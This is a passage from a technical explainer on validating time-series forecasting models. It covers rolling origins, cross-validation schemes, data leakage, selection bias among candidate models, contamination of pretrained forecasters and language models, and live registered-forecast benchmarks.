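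Whenever a predictor survived, Clark compared the selected model's one-step forecasts of the next 20 observations with those of an autoregression without the predictors. He applied four tests, each designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time. Two check whether the larger model's MSE is significantly lower. The other two are encompassing tests, which check whether the larger model's forecasts contain useful information missing from the smaller model's forecasts. The table shows how often each test wrongly indicated that the surviving predictors had forecasting value.

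| Test | Search used only the first 100 observations | Search used all 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower MSE, regression version (MSE-REG) | 4.6% | 22.4% |
| Encompassing, regression version (ENC-REG) | 8.1% | 30.3% |
| Lower MSE, F version (MSE-F) | 11.9% | 40.6% |
| Encompassing, newer version (ENC-NEW) | 20.2% | 50.6% |

The search followed by MSE-REG led the researcher to a false conclusion in about 3% of simulations when the search excluded the last 20 observations, and in about 15% when it included them (right-hand column). In both cases, each forecast used coefficients estimated only on earlier data. But in the second case, the later observations had already influenced which predictors the model contained. Withholding data from parameter estimation is therefore not enough if the same data were used to choose the form of the model.

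Tests on the later data can also fail to confirm a predictor that does help. When one of the ten candidates had a real effect, the search chose exactly the right model in 26% of simulations. In those simulations, the four tests confirmed the predictor 21% to 61% of the time with 20 later observations, and 51% to 90% of the time with 100. MSE-REG, which gave the fewest false alarms, also missed the real effect most often.

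Clark also applied the method to US inflation. Using data for 1965–1989, Clark selected energy prices, import prices and the share of factory capacity in use as predictors. On data for 1990–1999, all four tests supported the selected model over a plain autoregression. The later period has only 40 quarterly observations, but the result is much better evidence than the predictors' significance in the data used to select them.

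### What the validation period must have in common with the future

A low validation error is a reason to expect good forecasts only if the withheld months resemble the months to come. If only the $\varepsilon^2$ term of the squared error grows, the validation error will underestimate the forecast error, but the best candidate will probably still be the best. A change in the pattern $f$ does more harm because it affects some candidates more than others. For example, a validation year in which the shop ran constant promotions might favour a model that reacts strongly to recent sales, and that model could be a poor choice for a year without promotions.

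The validation forecasts must also resemble the real ones in their horizon and the information they use. A validation period from January to June would not test how well a model forecasts the Christmas peak, so the shop needs to withhold at least a full year.

### Several origins instead of one

The single split gives the shop one error at each horizon, and all twelve depend on how things stood at month 36. A rolling origin repeats the exercise from successive dates. The timelines below cover months 1–48, again with three months to a letter. The test year stays out of them, and dots mark unused months. In the first version the training period expands:

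```
TTTTTTTTVVVV....
TTTTTTTTTTVVVV..
TTTTTTTTTTTTVVVV
```

In the second, a window of fixed length slides along the series and drops the oldest months:

```
TTTTTTTTVVVV....
..TTTTTTTTVVVV..
....TTTTTTTTVVVV
```

The forecaster averages each candidate's errors over all the origins and chooses the candidate with the lowest average. If the origin moves one month at a time from month 24 to month 36, there are 13 origins with one error at each of 12 horizons, or 156 errors in all. These carry far less information than 156 independent errors would, because they come from only 24 different months and one unusual month can affect twelve of them.

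Tashman (2000) reviewed how forecasters test models on withheld data and recommended rolling origins, several test periods and recalibration, which means refitting the parameters at every origin. A forecaster can save computation by giving the model the latest observations as inputs but keeping its old parameters. Recalibrating a straight line takes almost no computation, but a large network tested at thirteen origins needs thirteen training runs per candidate, and a forecaster may reasonably use fewer origins.

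An expanding window suits a stable process because old data remain useful, whereas a sliding window suits a changing process, for which old data may be misleading. The choice should also match how the forecaster will fit the final model. If the forecaster validates models fitted to two-year windows but then fits the winner to all five years of data, the validation errors measure the accuracy of a different procedure from the one in use.

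### Cross-validation in blocks and at random

Rolling origins never use the first months for validation. Cross-validation uses every observation once for validation and the rest of the time for training. The blocked version divides the series into consecutive stretches and withholds each in turn, so most of the models train partly on data from after the validation block. With four one-year blocks, the timeline is:

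```
VVVVTTTTTTTTTTTT
TTTTVVVVTTTTTTTT
TTTTTTTTVVVVTTTT
TTTTTTTTTTTTVVVV
```

Some versions also leave a gap on either side of the block. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation deals the rows of the training table into $K$ groups at random. Here each letter is a single row, and $K$ is 4:

```
TVTTTTVTTTTVVTTT
VTTTTVTTTTVTTTTV
TTVTVTTTTVTTTVTT
TTTVTTTVVTTTTTVT
```

Bergmeir and Benítez write in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* that forecasters traditionally withhold the end of each series, which leaves part of the data unused. They contrast this with evaluations of machine-learning methods, which often use cross-validation despite theoretical doubts about dependence and change over time in the data.

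Shuffling the rows before withholding some would be a mistake for models that use the date as a predictor, as the shop's candidates do, because it tests how well they fill gaps, which is much easier than continuing the series. Suppose sales follow a random walk whose steps have variance 1, and a flexible curve estimates each withheld month as the average of the months before and after it. If the forecaster withholds one month at a time, the error variance is 0.5. A forecast can't use a later month. The best forecast repeats the last value, and its error variance rises from 1 at one month ahead to 12 at twelve months, averaging 6.5 over the year.

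An autoregression is different because each row includes the past values used to predict its target. Predicting a withheld target from its lags is therefore the same one-step task as real forecasting, even when some training rows come from later dates. The remaining risk is that the withheld noise is related to the fitted parameters, so the product $2\varepsilon(f-\hat{y})$ no longer averages zero. This can happen when the model has too few lags, because part of each row's error carries over into the next and neighbouring training rows then contain information about the withheld row's error.

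*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that ordinary K-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models whose errors are uncorrelated. This condition typically holds when a model includes all the lags it needs, and it can hold when the model includes too many. K-fold can therefore still detect overfitting, but it is unreliable for models with too few lags. The R function *CVar*, by Caceres and Hyndman, runs K-fold for autoregressions with random or blocked folds and includes a Ljung–Box test, a standard check for correlated errors.

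Bergmeir and colleagues supported their argument with 1,000 simulated series of 200 values from each of three stable processes. K-fold cross-validation estimated the forecast error more accurately than withholding the end of the series did. Part of that advantage probably comes from averaging over the whole series, since the withholding method used a single split. A rolling origin would have been a stronger alternative.

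Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, objects that uncorrelated errors are not quite sufficient, because a withheld target also serves as a lag in later rows and its noise therefore enters the data used to fit the parameters. For an autoregression with one lag, he shows that the average of the product is generally not zero, except in the last row, whose target is not a lag in any other row. The resulting bias can differ between candidates and so change their ranking. Lusompa proves that the bias exists but does not measure its size. Because it disappears as the series grows, it is a reason for caution about K-fold with fifty observations but only a weak reason to avoid K-fold with thousands.

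### When the process drifts

The case for cross-validation assumes a stationary series, and many real series are not stationary. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) compared eight validation schemes on simulated autoregressions with constant or slowly changing coefficients. When the coefficients were constant, cross-validation gave the most accurate estimates of forecast error. When they drifted, even by fairly small amounts, cross-validation often had the largest bias and variance, and schemes that always validate on data later than the fitting data did better. In a replication with daily prices of S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2015, the difference between the two kinds of scheme was about 10% of the estimated error.

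A small example shows how the bias arises. Suppose a product's average monthly sales were 100, 110, 120 and 130 in four successive years and will be 140 in the fifth, and a model forecasts the mean of its training data. Fitted to all four years, it forecasts 115 for the fifth, a squared error of 625. Blocked cross-validation withholds each year in turn and gives errors of 20, 6.7, 6.7 and 20, for an average squared error of only 222. The errors for the two middle years are small because those years lie between years in the training data. A single split that withholds the fourth year gives 400. A rolling origin that starts after the first year gives 242, hardly better than blocked cross-validation, because sales have risen for only a year or two by the time of its early test years. All three estimates are too low, and the single split is the closest because it tests only the most recent year.

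Results on real series are similar. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) builds on an earlier comparison of validation schemes that used 174 series from several fields. The comparison used each scheme to estimate a model's error from the first 70% of a series, then measured how far that estimate was from the model's actual error on the last 30%. Blocked cross-validation gave the closest estimates for the 97 stationary series. For the 77 non-stationary series, the best scheme was a forward split repeated from ten randomly chosen origins. Ordinary K-fold gave the worst estimates overall.

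### Estimating the error and choosing the model

A scheme that estimates errors badly can still choose well. Suppose three models have true forecast errors of 10, 11 and 12, and one scheme estimates them as 13, 14 and 15. Every estimate is 3 too high, but a bias shared by all the candidates does not change their order, so the scheme still picks the best model. Another scheme estimates the errors as 11, 10.5 and 12, which is off by only 0.5 on average, but it picks the second-best model. A scheme has to get the differences between candidates right to choose well, and also their level if it is to tell the owner how large the errors will be.

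Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares tested how well ten schemes choose forecasting models on 3,111 series, most of them daily and each with at least 500 observations. They applied each scheme to the first 70% of each series to choose one of 50 models, then used the last 30% to find which model was actually best. The table gives the median loss across series for six of the schemes, where loss is the percentage by which the chosen model's root mean squared error (the square root of the MSE) exceeded the best model's.

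| Scheme | Best model chosen | Median loss, all series | Median loss, series under 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% |
| Forward split from ten random origins | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Rolling origin, expanding window | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Rolling origin, sliding window | 7% | 0.34% | 1.70% |
| Blocked cross-validation | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% |
| Ordinary K-fold | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% |

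Every scheme found the best model more often than the 2% expected from choosing at random, but none found it more than 10% of the time. The typical loss was still small, because with 50 candidates the best few are often nearly equal. The single split differed most clearly from the other schemes. On the shorter series, the spread of the results implies that its loss was at least 5.8% in a quarter of cases.

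Ordinary K-fold was the worst scheme for estimating error on the 174 series, but it chose models about as well as the best schemes here. All 50 models were autoregressive and all the forecasts were one step ahead, the setting in which Bergmeir and colleagues defend K-fold. The result does not extend to the shop's date-based models or to forecasts a year ahead. The sliding window did worse, but each window contained only a tenth of the data available for choosing.

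The evidence for dropping early origins is weak, though doing so saves computing time. Early origins may mislead when a series is short, because the models then train on very little data. Cerqueira and colleagues tried dropping the first 40% of origins from the expanding scheme. On the shorter series, this reduced the median loss from 1.44% to 1.30% when they averaged each model's rank across origins, but the loss stayed at 1.39% when they averaged the errors themselves.

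### Splitting across series as well as time

Global models offer another way to withhold data, because a forecaster can leave out entire series. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, compared this with the usual split by time. In the timelines, h marks history that the model receives as lags when it forecasts but that plays no part in training:

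```
            By time             Across series as well
Series 1    TTTTTTTTTTTTVVVV    TTTTTTTTTTTT....
Series 2    TTTTTTTTTTTTVVVV    TTTTTTTTTTTT....
Series 3    TTTTTTTTTTTTVVVV    hhhhhhhhhhhhVVVV
```

The split by time measures how well a network continues series it has trained on. The split across series measures how well it forecasts series it has not trained on, also at dates later than its training data. The experiment used 11 datasets, with 5,776 series in total, and ten kinds of neural network. It used each split to choose a network for each dataset. The chosen network was retrained on all the data available for choosing and then forecast a final stretch of every series. In the main version, 30% of the series appeared only in that final stretch, like products a shop has just begun to sell. In the other version, all the series were available from the start.

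The table compares the split by time with the simplest split across series, which withholds 30% of the available series once. Errors are in MASE, which is scaled by the error of a seasonal naive forecast, and each figure is the average of three repetitions with different random seeds.

| Measure | New series: by time | New series: across series | No new series: by time | No new series: across series |
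|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between estimated and actual error | 0.109 | 0.141 | 0.092 | 0.109 |
| Best network chosen | 27% | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| Forecast error of the chosen network | 0.883 | 0.858 | 0.849 | 0.864 |

For global networks too, the best scheme for estimating error was not the best for choosing a model when new series appeared. The split by time gave the closest error estimates of the seven schemes in the study but led to worse forecasts than the split across series. When no new series appeared, the split by time was better than the split across series at both tasks.

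The advantage of splitting across series is less certain than the averages suggest. About 70% of the gap between 0.883 and 0.858 comes from one dataset, Weather, which has only 21 series. Without it, the averages would be 0.859 and 0.852. The percentages for choosing the best network correspond to 9 and 12 successes in 33 attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the split across series had the lower error on 7 of the 11 datasets, and all five of the other schemes that withheld series also had a lower average error than the split by time. In the version without new series, where the gap favors the split by time, about half of it also comes from a single dataset.

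Both results are in the direction one would expect if validation data should resemble the forecasting task, and that is a better reason to follow them than the size of the gaps. A retail chain that adds products every month has reason to leave some products out of training when it chooses a global model, and then to use a split by time to estimate how large the errors will be. A chain with a fixed product range can use the split by time both to choose the model and to estimate its errors.

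## How a validation period stops being independent

A validation period gives a fair comparison only as long as its noise is independent of everything the forecaster used to build the models. Leakage occurs when information from the validation or test period reaches a model before the forecaster scores it. It usually makes the validation error understate the forecast error, as the in-sample error does. Most leakage is accidental, and a low validation error may be the only sign of it.

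### Targets that cross the boundary

Suppose the shop's owner orders stock for three months at a time and wants forecasts of total sales over the next three months. Each row of the training table then has a target that takes three months to complete. The training period ends at month 36. In this timeline, t marks the months in a training target and v those in the first validation target:

```
Month       34  35  36 | 37  38  39
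Origin 33    t   t   t |
Origin 34        t   t |  t
Origin 35            t |  t   t
Origin 36              |  v   v   v
```

The rows with origins 34 and 35 start inside the training period, but their targets include sales from months 37 and 38. Suppose sales are pure noise with a variance of 1 each month. The best forecast of a three-month total is the mean, with an error variance of 3. A model that repeats the latest target in its table should have an error variance of 6. But if the row for origin 35 stays in the table, the model uses the total for months 36–38 as its forecast for months 37–39. The two shared months cancel, so the error variance falls to 2 and the model appears to beat the mean even though it is useless.

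The remedy, which finance researchers call purging, is to delete every training row whose target extends into the validation period. For a target that spans $h$ months, this leaves a gap of $h-1$ rows. Purging also applies to direct forecasts twelve months ahead, where the last usable training row has its origin at month 24 because its target is month 36.

After a single split, only the first $h-1$ validation forecasts benefit from the overlap, so they look more accurate than the later ones. If the forecaster shuffles the rows, nearly every validation row has overlapping neighbours in the training data, and the measured error is too low throughout. In both cases, if widening the gap by a few more rows raises the error sharply, the model was probably using the overlap. In blocked cross-validation, training data resume after the validation block, so the forecaster has to purge at both ends.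 Many forecasters also drop a further stretch of rows after the block, called an embargo, because those rows contain validation observations as lags.

Smoothing can carry data across the boundary as well. A centred five-month average for month 36 includes months 37 and 38. An average of only the current and earlier months does not have this problem.

A model can legitimately use past values as inputs, even when they come from the validation period. A forecast of month 38 made at the end of month 37 may use month 37's sales, because the owner would know them by then. An autoregression that forecasts one step ahead therefore needs no gap before the validation period, and leaving twelve months empty because the model has twelve lags would waste a year of data. However, each input must be the version that was available at the forecast origin, and statistical agencies often revise their figures.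 *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform for live forecasting contests that stores each version of its electricity data, so that researchers can check which values were available to a model at the time.

### Preparing the whole series before the cut

Forecasters often remove trend and season from a series before dividing it, since doing so once is convenient. Take again a product whose sales are pure noise around a straight line. Suppose the forecaster estimates a trend, with or without month effects, subtracts it from the series and forecasts zero for what remains. The expected errors for months 37–48, in units of the noise variance, depend on which months went into the estimate:

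| Months used for the estimate | Trend only | Trend and month effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1–36 | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| 1–48 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The first row gives the true out-of-sample errors, which match those for the single split in the previous section. In the second row, both errors are below 1, which no real forecast could achieve on average, and the ranking is reversed. Each month effect in that row includes the validation observation it helps to forecast, with a weight of more than a quarter.

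Scaling can also leak information from the validation period into training. Min-max scaling turns the lowest value of a series into 0 and the highest into 1. If the highest value of a sales series falls in the validation year, the scaled training data may peak at 0.6, which reveals that sales will rise. A least-squares regression makes the same forecasts whatever the scale of its predictors, but a global network trained on many series can learn that those still below 1 tend to reach it later. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Time Series Foundation Models*, avoided this in a stock-market experiment by setting the scale from the S&P 500 index's 2015–2019 values and applying it to 2020.

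Choosing predictors before the cut has the same effect, as Clark's searches through useless predictors showed.

To keep the validation period independent, the forecaster should treat each preparation step as part of fitting and repeat it at every forecast origin, using only the data available then. The forecaster can test for leaks by replacing the withheld months with arbitrary numbers, rerunning the whole program and comparing the forecasts made at month 36 with the original ones. If they differ, some step used the later months. The test can't detect decisions the forecaster made by hand after looking at a plot of all the data.

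### Related series that run past the cut

In a global model, one series can leak information about another. Suppose ten shops in a city share a random shock each month, with a variance of 1, and each also has its own noise with a variance of 1. Nobody can predict either, so a forecast that uses only earlier data has an error variance of 2. If the training data for nine of the shops run through the validation year, and the model receives the date as an input, it can learn each month's shared shock from those nine. Its error variance for the tenth shop then falls to about 1.1.

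Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz that shows how related series can leak information about a test period. A model trained on bus, train and road traffic in Madrid forecast metro ridership, which was not in its training data. Its mean absolute error was 439 when all the training series stopped before the metro test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued to the end of that period.

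Those series are unusually alike, so Meyer and colleagues also tested a case in which related series were a small part of the training data. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and had it forecast the S&P 500 during 2020. The seven indices stopped in December 2019 in one version and continued through 2020, including that spring's crash, in the other. The extra data added only about 1,600 overlapping observations to a training set of about 205,000. Over ten runs, the MAE up to the start of May averaged 217 without the overlap and 190 with it. For the rest of the test period, the two versions had about the same error.

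This is good evidence that a small overlap can matter, but the size of the effect is uncertain. All ten runs concern the same crash, and one of the seven indices was the Dow Jones, which follows the same American market as the S&P 500. The researchers also tuned the overlapping version's settings on the second half of 2020, which may explain part of its advantage.

The forecaster can prevent this leak by ending the training data for every series on the same calendar date. Withholding the last fifth of each series does not do this when the series end on different dates.

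### Choosing the winner from many candidates

Careful bookkeeping can prevent the leaks described so far, but not the one that comes from using a validation period as intended, because choosing a model by its validation error is itself a form of fitting.

Suppose 20 models are equally good, with a true error of 1.00, and chance adds to each one's validation error an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of 20 independent normal values is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The winner's validation error will therefore be about $1.00-1.87\times0.05=0.91$, but its forecasts will have an error of 1.00. The more models the forecaster compares, the larger the discrepancy:

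| Equally good models compared | Average validation error of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |

Here the choice doesn't make the forecasts worse, and only the reported error is wrong. When the models differ in accuracy, noise can also lead to choosing a worse one. If one of the 20 models had a true error of 0.95, it would be chosen only about 23% of the time.

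A standard deviation of 0.05 is optimistic for the shop, because it takes about 800 independent Gaussian errors to estimate an MSE that precisely. With twelve errors, the standard deviation is 0.41. But candidates that forecast the same months share much of their noise, which shifts all their scores together. If the noise in any two scores had a correlation of 0.9, the winner's score in the example of 20 models would be 0.97 instead of 0.91.

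The usual sign that a validation period is no longer independent is that the chosen model's test error exceeds its validation error by more than a change in the series would explain. Every variant the forecaster tried counts as a candidate, including different random seeds and ways of preparing the data. Trying fewer candidates and using a longer validation period both reduce the problem.

The test period gives an unbiased estimate of the winning model's error only the first time the forecaster uses it. A forecaster who dislikes the test result, changes the model and tests again has started to choose models on the test period. After five such attempts with equally good models and the same independent noise, the lowest test error would average 0.94. Researchers across a whole field can make this mistake on public data. Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026) write in *Impermanent* that fixed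 benchmarks can overstate the accuracy of pretrained forecasters, for example when researchers choose models by their test scores.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Investment researchers face an extreme version of this problem, because a computer can test billions of variants of a trading strategy on the same price history. They call each test a backtest. *Research uncovers new sources of financial model risk*, a news article on Risk.net, describes a measure of the problem that David Bailey, Jonathan Borwein, Marcos López de Prado and Qiji Jim Zhu developed. Their "probability of backtest overfitting" is the probability that the strategy that does best on the data used to choose it will do worse than the median strategy on other data.

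To estimate it, Bailey and colleagues divide the record into blocks. They pick the best strategy on half of the blocks, find its rank on the other half, and repeat this for every way of choosing half the blocks. Suppose three forecasting models have these errors in four blocks:

| Model | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
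| C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks. In four of them, B has the lowest average error on both the chosen blocks and the remaining two. Choosing on blocks 1 and 2 selects A, which comes last on blocks 3 and 4, while choosing on blocks 3 and 4 selects C, which comes last on blocks 1 and 2. The selected model therefore ranks below the median on the remaining blocks in two cases out of six, so the estimated probability of this happening is 33%. For many equally good models with independent noise, it would be about 50%, meaning that choosing by past results is no better than choosing at random.

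The measure evaluates the method used to choose a model rather than the model itself. A group of strategies with a high probability of overfitting may still contain a good one, but using the measure to find it would turn the entire record into training data.

A winning strategy may also disappoint for reasons other than overfitting. The same article reports a study of 90 models for forecasting stock markets, in which the very best performers showed no significant persistence outside the calibration data. Eduard Baitinger, one of the researchers, attributes this to investors adopting the most profitable models until the advantage disappears. A shop forecasting its own sales does not face that problem, but it is just as exposed to overfitting.

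### Pretrained forecasters and public data

Much of a pretrained forecaster's fitting happens before the user chooses a validation period. The training data probably don't include a shop's own sales records, but they may include other series from the same years. If the validation data are public, the model may have trained on them.

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 15 prominent pretrained forecasters and found that only 7% of the datasets had never been used to train or fine-tune any of them. For example, the developers of Lag-Llama and Timer trained their models on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used for testing, so nobody can use it to compare Chronos fairly with Lag-Llama. Some datasets also circulate under several names, and one is a copy of part of another with every value divided by 1,000. Meyer and colleagues found no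 developer who had tested a model on its own training data, but the overlap becomes a problem when someone else compares several models. *It's TIME* (2026), which presents a newer benchmark, adds that overlap is harder to spot in series of numbers than in text, because readers can't recognise the numbers by their meaning.

*FoundTS* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is one such comparison. According to Meyer and colleagues, it unintentionally included three datasets on which TimesFM and two other models, UniTS and TTM, had trained. They report that the overlap gave these models an MSE "47% - 184%" lower than that of the best models without it. An MSE can't be more than 100% lower than another, so the percentages must have a different base, which Meyer and colleagues don't state. They may have divided the difference between the two errors by the smaller one, in which case the overlapping models'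 errors were 32% to 65% lower. On datasets without overlap, the best pretrained model led by only 0.3% to 14%. Because the two ranges come from different datasets, overlap may not explain the whole difference.

Another comparison uses two versions of the pretrained forecaster Moirai. Aksu and colleagues trained one without their evaluation data, while the original had trained on a small part of it. The original's average percentage error was lower by 4 percentage points for the small model, 13 for the medium one and 34 for the large one. Meyer and colleagues' table lists some results twice, under different datasets, but counting them once only reduces the large model's gap to about 32 points. The two versions also had different training collections, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the overlap alone.

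In a newer study, *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found no sign of an advantage on daily records from American rain gauges. They matched 299 stretches of 576 days, value by value, with the published training files of Chronos, and compared them with 300 stretches from other gauges in the same network and years. Four versions of Chronos did slightly worse on the stretches from their training files. After adjusting for how difficult the stretches were, the largest advantage consistent with the data was about 5% to 6% of the models' error score. Five models from other families, which had apparently not trained on either set of gauges, also did worse on the stretches from Chronos's training files, which suggests that those gauges are harder to forecast. The study was too small to detect an advantage below 11.5% reliably,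 so it is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

Yang and colleagues then added copies of rain records to a training set and continued training six models on it. Most forecast the added stretches detectably better after training on them 8 to 80 times, depending on the model. Chronos's original training had included each day of the rain records only about once, which may explain why it had shown no visible advantage. The two TimesFM models also improved on stretches that their training data contained only as near-copies or blended with other series. Moirai showed no effect even after 320 exposures, but the experiment included only its small version, which had also gained least in the earlier comparison. Finding no effect in one model is therefore weak evidence that another is unaffected.

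*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, requires anyone who submits a pretrained model to report the tasks whose data it trained on. The benchmark replaces the model's scores on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, an older model that trained on none of the tasks' data. Dropping the tasks instead would either leave models with scores on different sets of tasks or shrink the benchmark with each new submission. Moirai-2.0 had trained on data from 28% of the tasks, TimesFM-2.5 on data from 10% and Chronos-2 on data from none.

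The substitution can raise a weak model's score and lower a strong one's, and several of the benchmark's authors also developed Chronos. Reassuringly, the other models kept the same order when Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks on which any remaining model had overlap. The rule also does not count training on the same series at another frequency, such as weekly totals of daily data, as overlap. Meyer and colleagues argue that it should, because the two versions share the same trends and seasons.

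### Language models asked about the past

General-purpose language models have the same problem when researchers ask them to forecast events from before the end of their training data. A model asked to predict share prices for early 2020 may have been trained on reports of the crash. Limiting the prompt to news from 2019 does not help, because the information is in the model's parameters.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses separate regressions to test whether a model has memorised outcomes and whether that memory affects its forecasts. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, over the period after GPT-3.5's training data end. If memory drives the results, the two models should diverge there. But GPT-4o is also more capable, so a divergence would not prove that memory was the cause. The paper also builds a portfolio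 purely from the currency returns the model recalls and uses it as a benchmark.

A more direct method is to train models that cannot know the future. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this with a series of language models trained from scratch, each on text up to a different year. To measure the effect of hindsight, it compares two scores for the same company headlines. One, $s^f$, comes from a model whose training data end before the year of the headline, and the other, $s^b$, comes from the latest model. Leaving out the terms for company and date, the regression for the stock's later return $r$ is

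$$r=\beta_1 s^f+\beta_2\,(s^b-s^f)+\text{noise}.$$

A positive $\beta_2$ means that hindsight adds predictive power a real forecaster would not have had. The paper concludes that hindsight inflates performance, though not in every family of models it examined. The models' ability to predict text worsens steadily for text written after their cutoff, which is consistent with their training dates.

Training a language model to forecast can create a new information leak. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that once a model has learned the outcomes of some past events, it forecasts the next one with information from after its original cutoff date. Training on events in date order prevents the model from seeing later outcomes before it forecasts earlier events, but then it practises only short-range forecasts.

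### Forecasts registered before the outcome exists

Testing a pretrained model only on dates after its release ensures that it cannot have memorised the test observations. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, started all their forecasts on 1 January 2026, when the six pretrained models they tested were already public. Pretrained models came first on five of seven groups of series. Theta, a classical method, ranked first on electricity, though without a statistically clear lead, and no method stood out on exchange rates.

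Pretrained models had their largest advantage on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best one's MASE was 28% lower than the best classical method's. Wikipedia visits also make up most of TimesFM's training data. TimesFM models ranked ahead of Chronos models by an average of 0.53 places on the Wikipedia series, compared with 0.09 elsewhere. Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute this modest difference to familiarity with this kind of series, which a later test period does not remove. Such familiarity is a benefit, not leakage, for someone who needs forecasts of Wikipedia visits, but the result would mislead someone choosing a model for a very different series.

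A later test period can also be used repeatedly to choose a model, because whoever runs the test can already see the outcomes. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), which compares forecasts for the carbon emissions of Nordic electricity, separates testing on later data from forecasting before the outcomes are known. Its withheld hours all come after the release of the newest model, in October 2026, but the researchers computed the forecasts for those hours once the outcomes were known. In a separate log, a program issues each forecast a few hours after its origin, while most of the 96 hours it covers are still in the future.

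*TS-Arena* requires participants to register their forecasts in advance. At the start of each round, they receive the data up to that moment and must submit before the next observation arrives, which for some series leaves less than 15 minutes. Its published results for 2025 are weaker evidence than this design suggests, because they are backtests in which each model joined only after its release. Pretrained models ranked highest, but the intervals around the leaders' ratings overlapped. TiRex had a lower average MASE than Chronos-2 (0.682 against 0.732), but the averages cover different months because Chronos-2 joined only in October.

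Garza and colleagues run a similar live benchmark on activity at 400 software projects on GitHub. In results up to 12 February 2026, the four pretrained models held the top four places. TimesFM's median error was 0.61 times that of always forecasting zero, and the seasonal naive forecast's was 1.27 times that of always forecasting zero. At least one of the early forecasts must have been reconstructed later, because the first monthly forecast origin, 1 October 2025, is earlier than the release of Chronos-2, one of the four models. For language models, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a platform on which forecasters commit to a sealed forecast and reveal it later, but the platform had not yet produced prospective results.

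Researchers should use new data to compare models with each other, not to compare a model's new error with its old one, because one period can be easier to forecast than another. In the rain-gauge study, records from after the models' release were easier to forecast than older ones, by about twice the difference the researchers were trying to measure.

Shchur and colleagues object that registered forecasts are impractical for developing models because the outcomes take months to come in, and they see such forecasts as a complement to fixed benchmarks. The shop's forecaster can register forecasts without a platform by saving every candidate's forecasts before each month's sales come in. The first twelve-month-ahead error will be available after a year, and twelve of them after almost two years.

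## What withholding data costs in short series

Registering forecasts lets a forecaster use every recorded month for fitting, but the results take a year or two to arrive. A forecaster who needs to choose now has to withhold some of those months, which causes two problems in a short series. The forecaster fits the candidates to fewer months, which makes them all less accurate, and compares them on so few months that one can win by luck. Shortening the validation period reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

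### Fewer months for fitting

The regression formula for forecast error gives the size of the first cost. With a noise variance of 1, the expected errors are:

| Parameters | Fitted to 60 months | Fitted to 48 | Fitted to 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| 12 | 1.26 | 1.34 | 1.52 |
| 24 | 1.69 | 2.04 | 3.18 |

Withholding 12 of the 60 months raises the expected error by less than 1% for a model with 2 parameters, by 7% for one with 12 and by 21% for one with 24. Validation compares models fitted to 48 months, but the chosen model will be refitted to all 60 before it is used to forecast next year, so the comparison is biased towards simple models.

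The 2-parameter model leaves out ten of the 12-parameter model's predictors, which raises the unexplained variance above the larger model's value of 1. When both are fitted to all 60 months, the larger model forecasts better if the smaller model's unexplained variance exceeds 1.21. Withholding 12 months for validation leaves 48 for fitting, and the larger model then has the lower expected validation error only if that variance exceeds 1.29. Withholding 24 months raises the threshold to 1.43. If the variance lies between 1.21 and the higher threshold, validation on average favours the smaller model, even though the larger one would forecast better after refitting to all 60 months. The smaller model's error is then at most 6% above the larger one's with 12 months withheld, but can be 18% above with 24.

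### Noise in a short validation period

The second drawback, the imprecision of an error estimate based on few months, is usually larger. The square of a Gaussian error with variance $\sigma^2$ has mean $\sigma^2$ and variance $2\sigma^4$, so an MSE computed from $m$ independent errors has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/m}$. That is 41% for 12 months and 29% for 24. Reducing it to 10% would take 200 months, almost 17 years of sales. The shop's twelve errors all come from a single forecast origin, so their MSE may be even less precise than this formula implies.

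Comparing models on the same months cancels part of this noise, because an unusual month raises every candidate's error. If two equally accurate models have errors with correlation $\rho$, the difference between their MSEs has a standard deviation of

$$2\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{m}}.$$

Over 12 months, the standard error of the difference between two candidates' mean squared errors is 58% of $\sigma^2$ if their errors are uncorrelated, 25% if the correlation is 0.9 and 8% if it is 0.99. Candidates that share most of their form, such as two regressions on overlapping predictors, are therefore easier to compare than the uncertainty in their individual scores suggests.

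Suppose one model's true MSE is 20% lower than another's. In a 12-month validation period, the better model has the lower error 65% of the time if the two models' errors are independent, and 80% of the time if their correlation is 0.9. In a 40-month period, the figures are 76% and 94%.

### How long it takes to confirm an improvement

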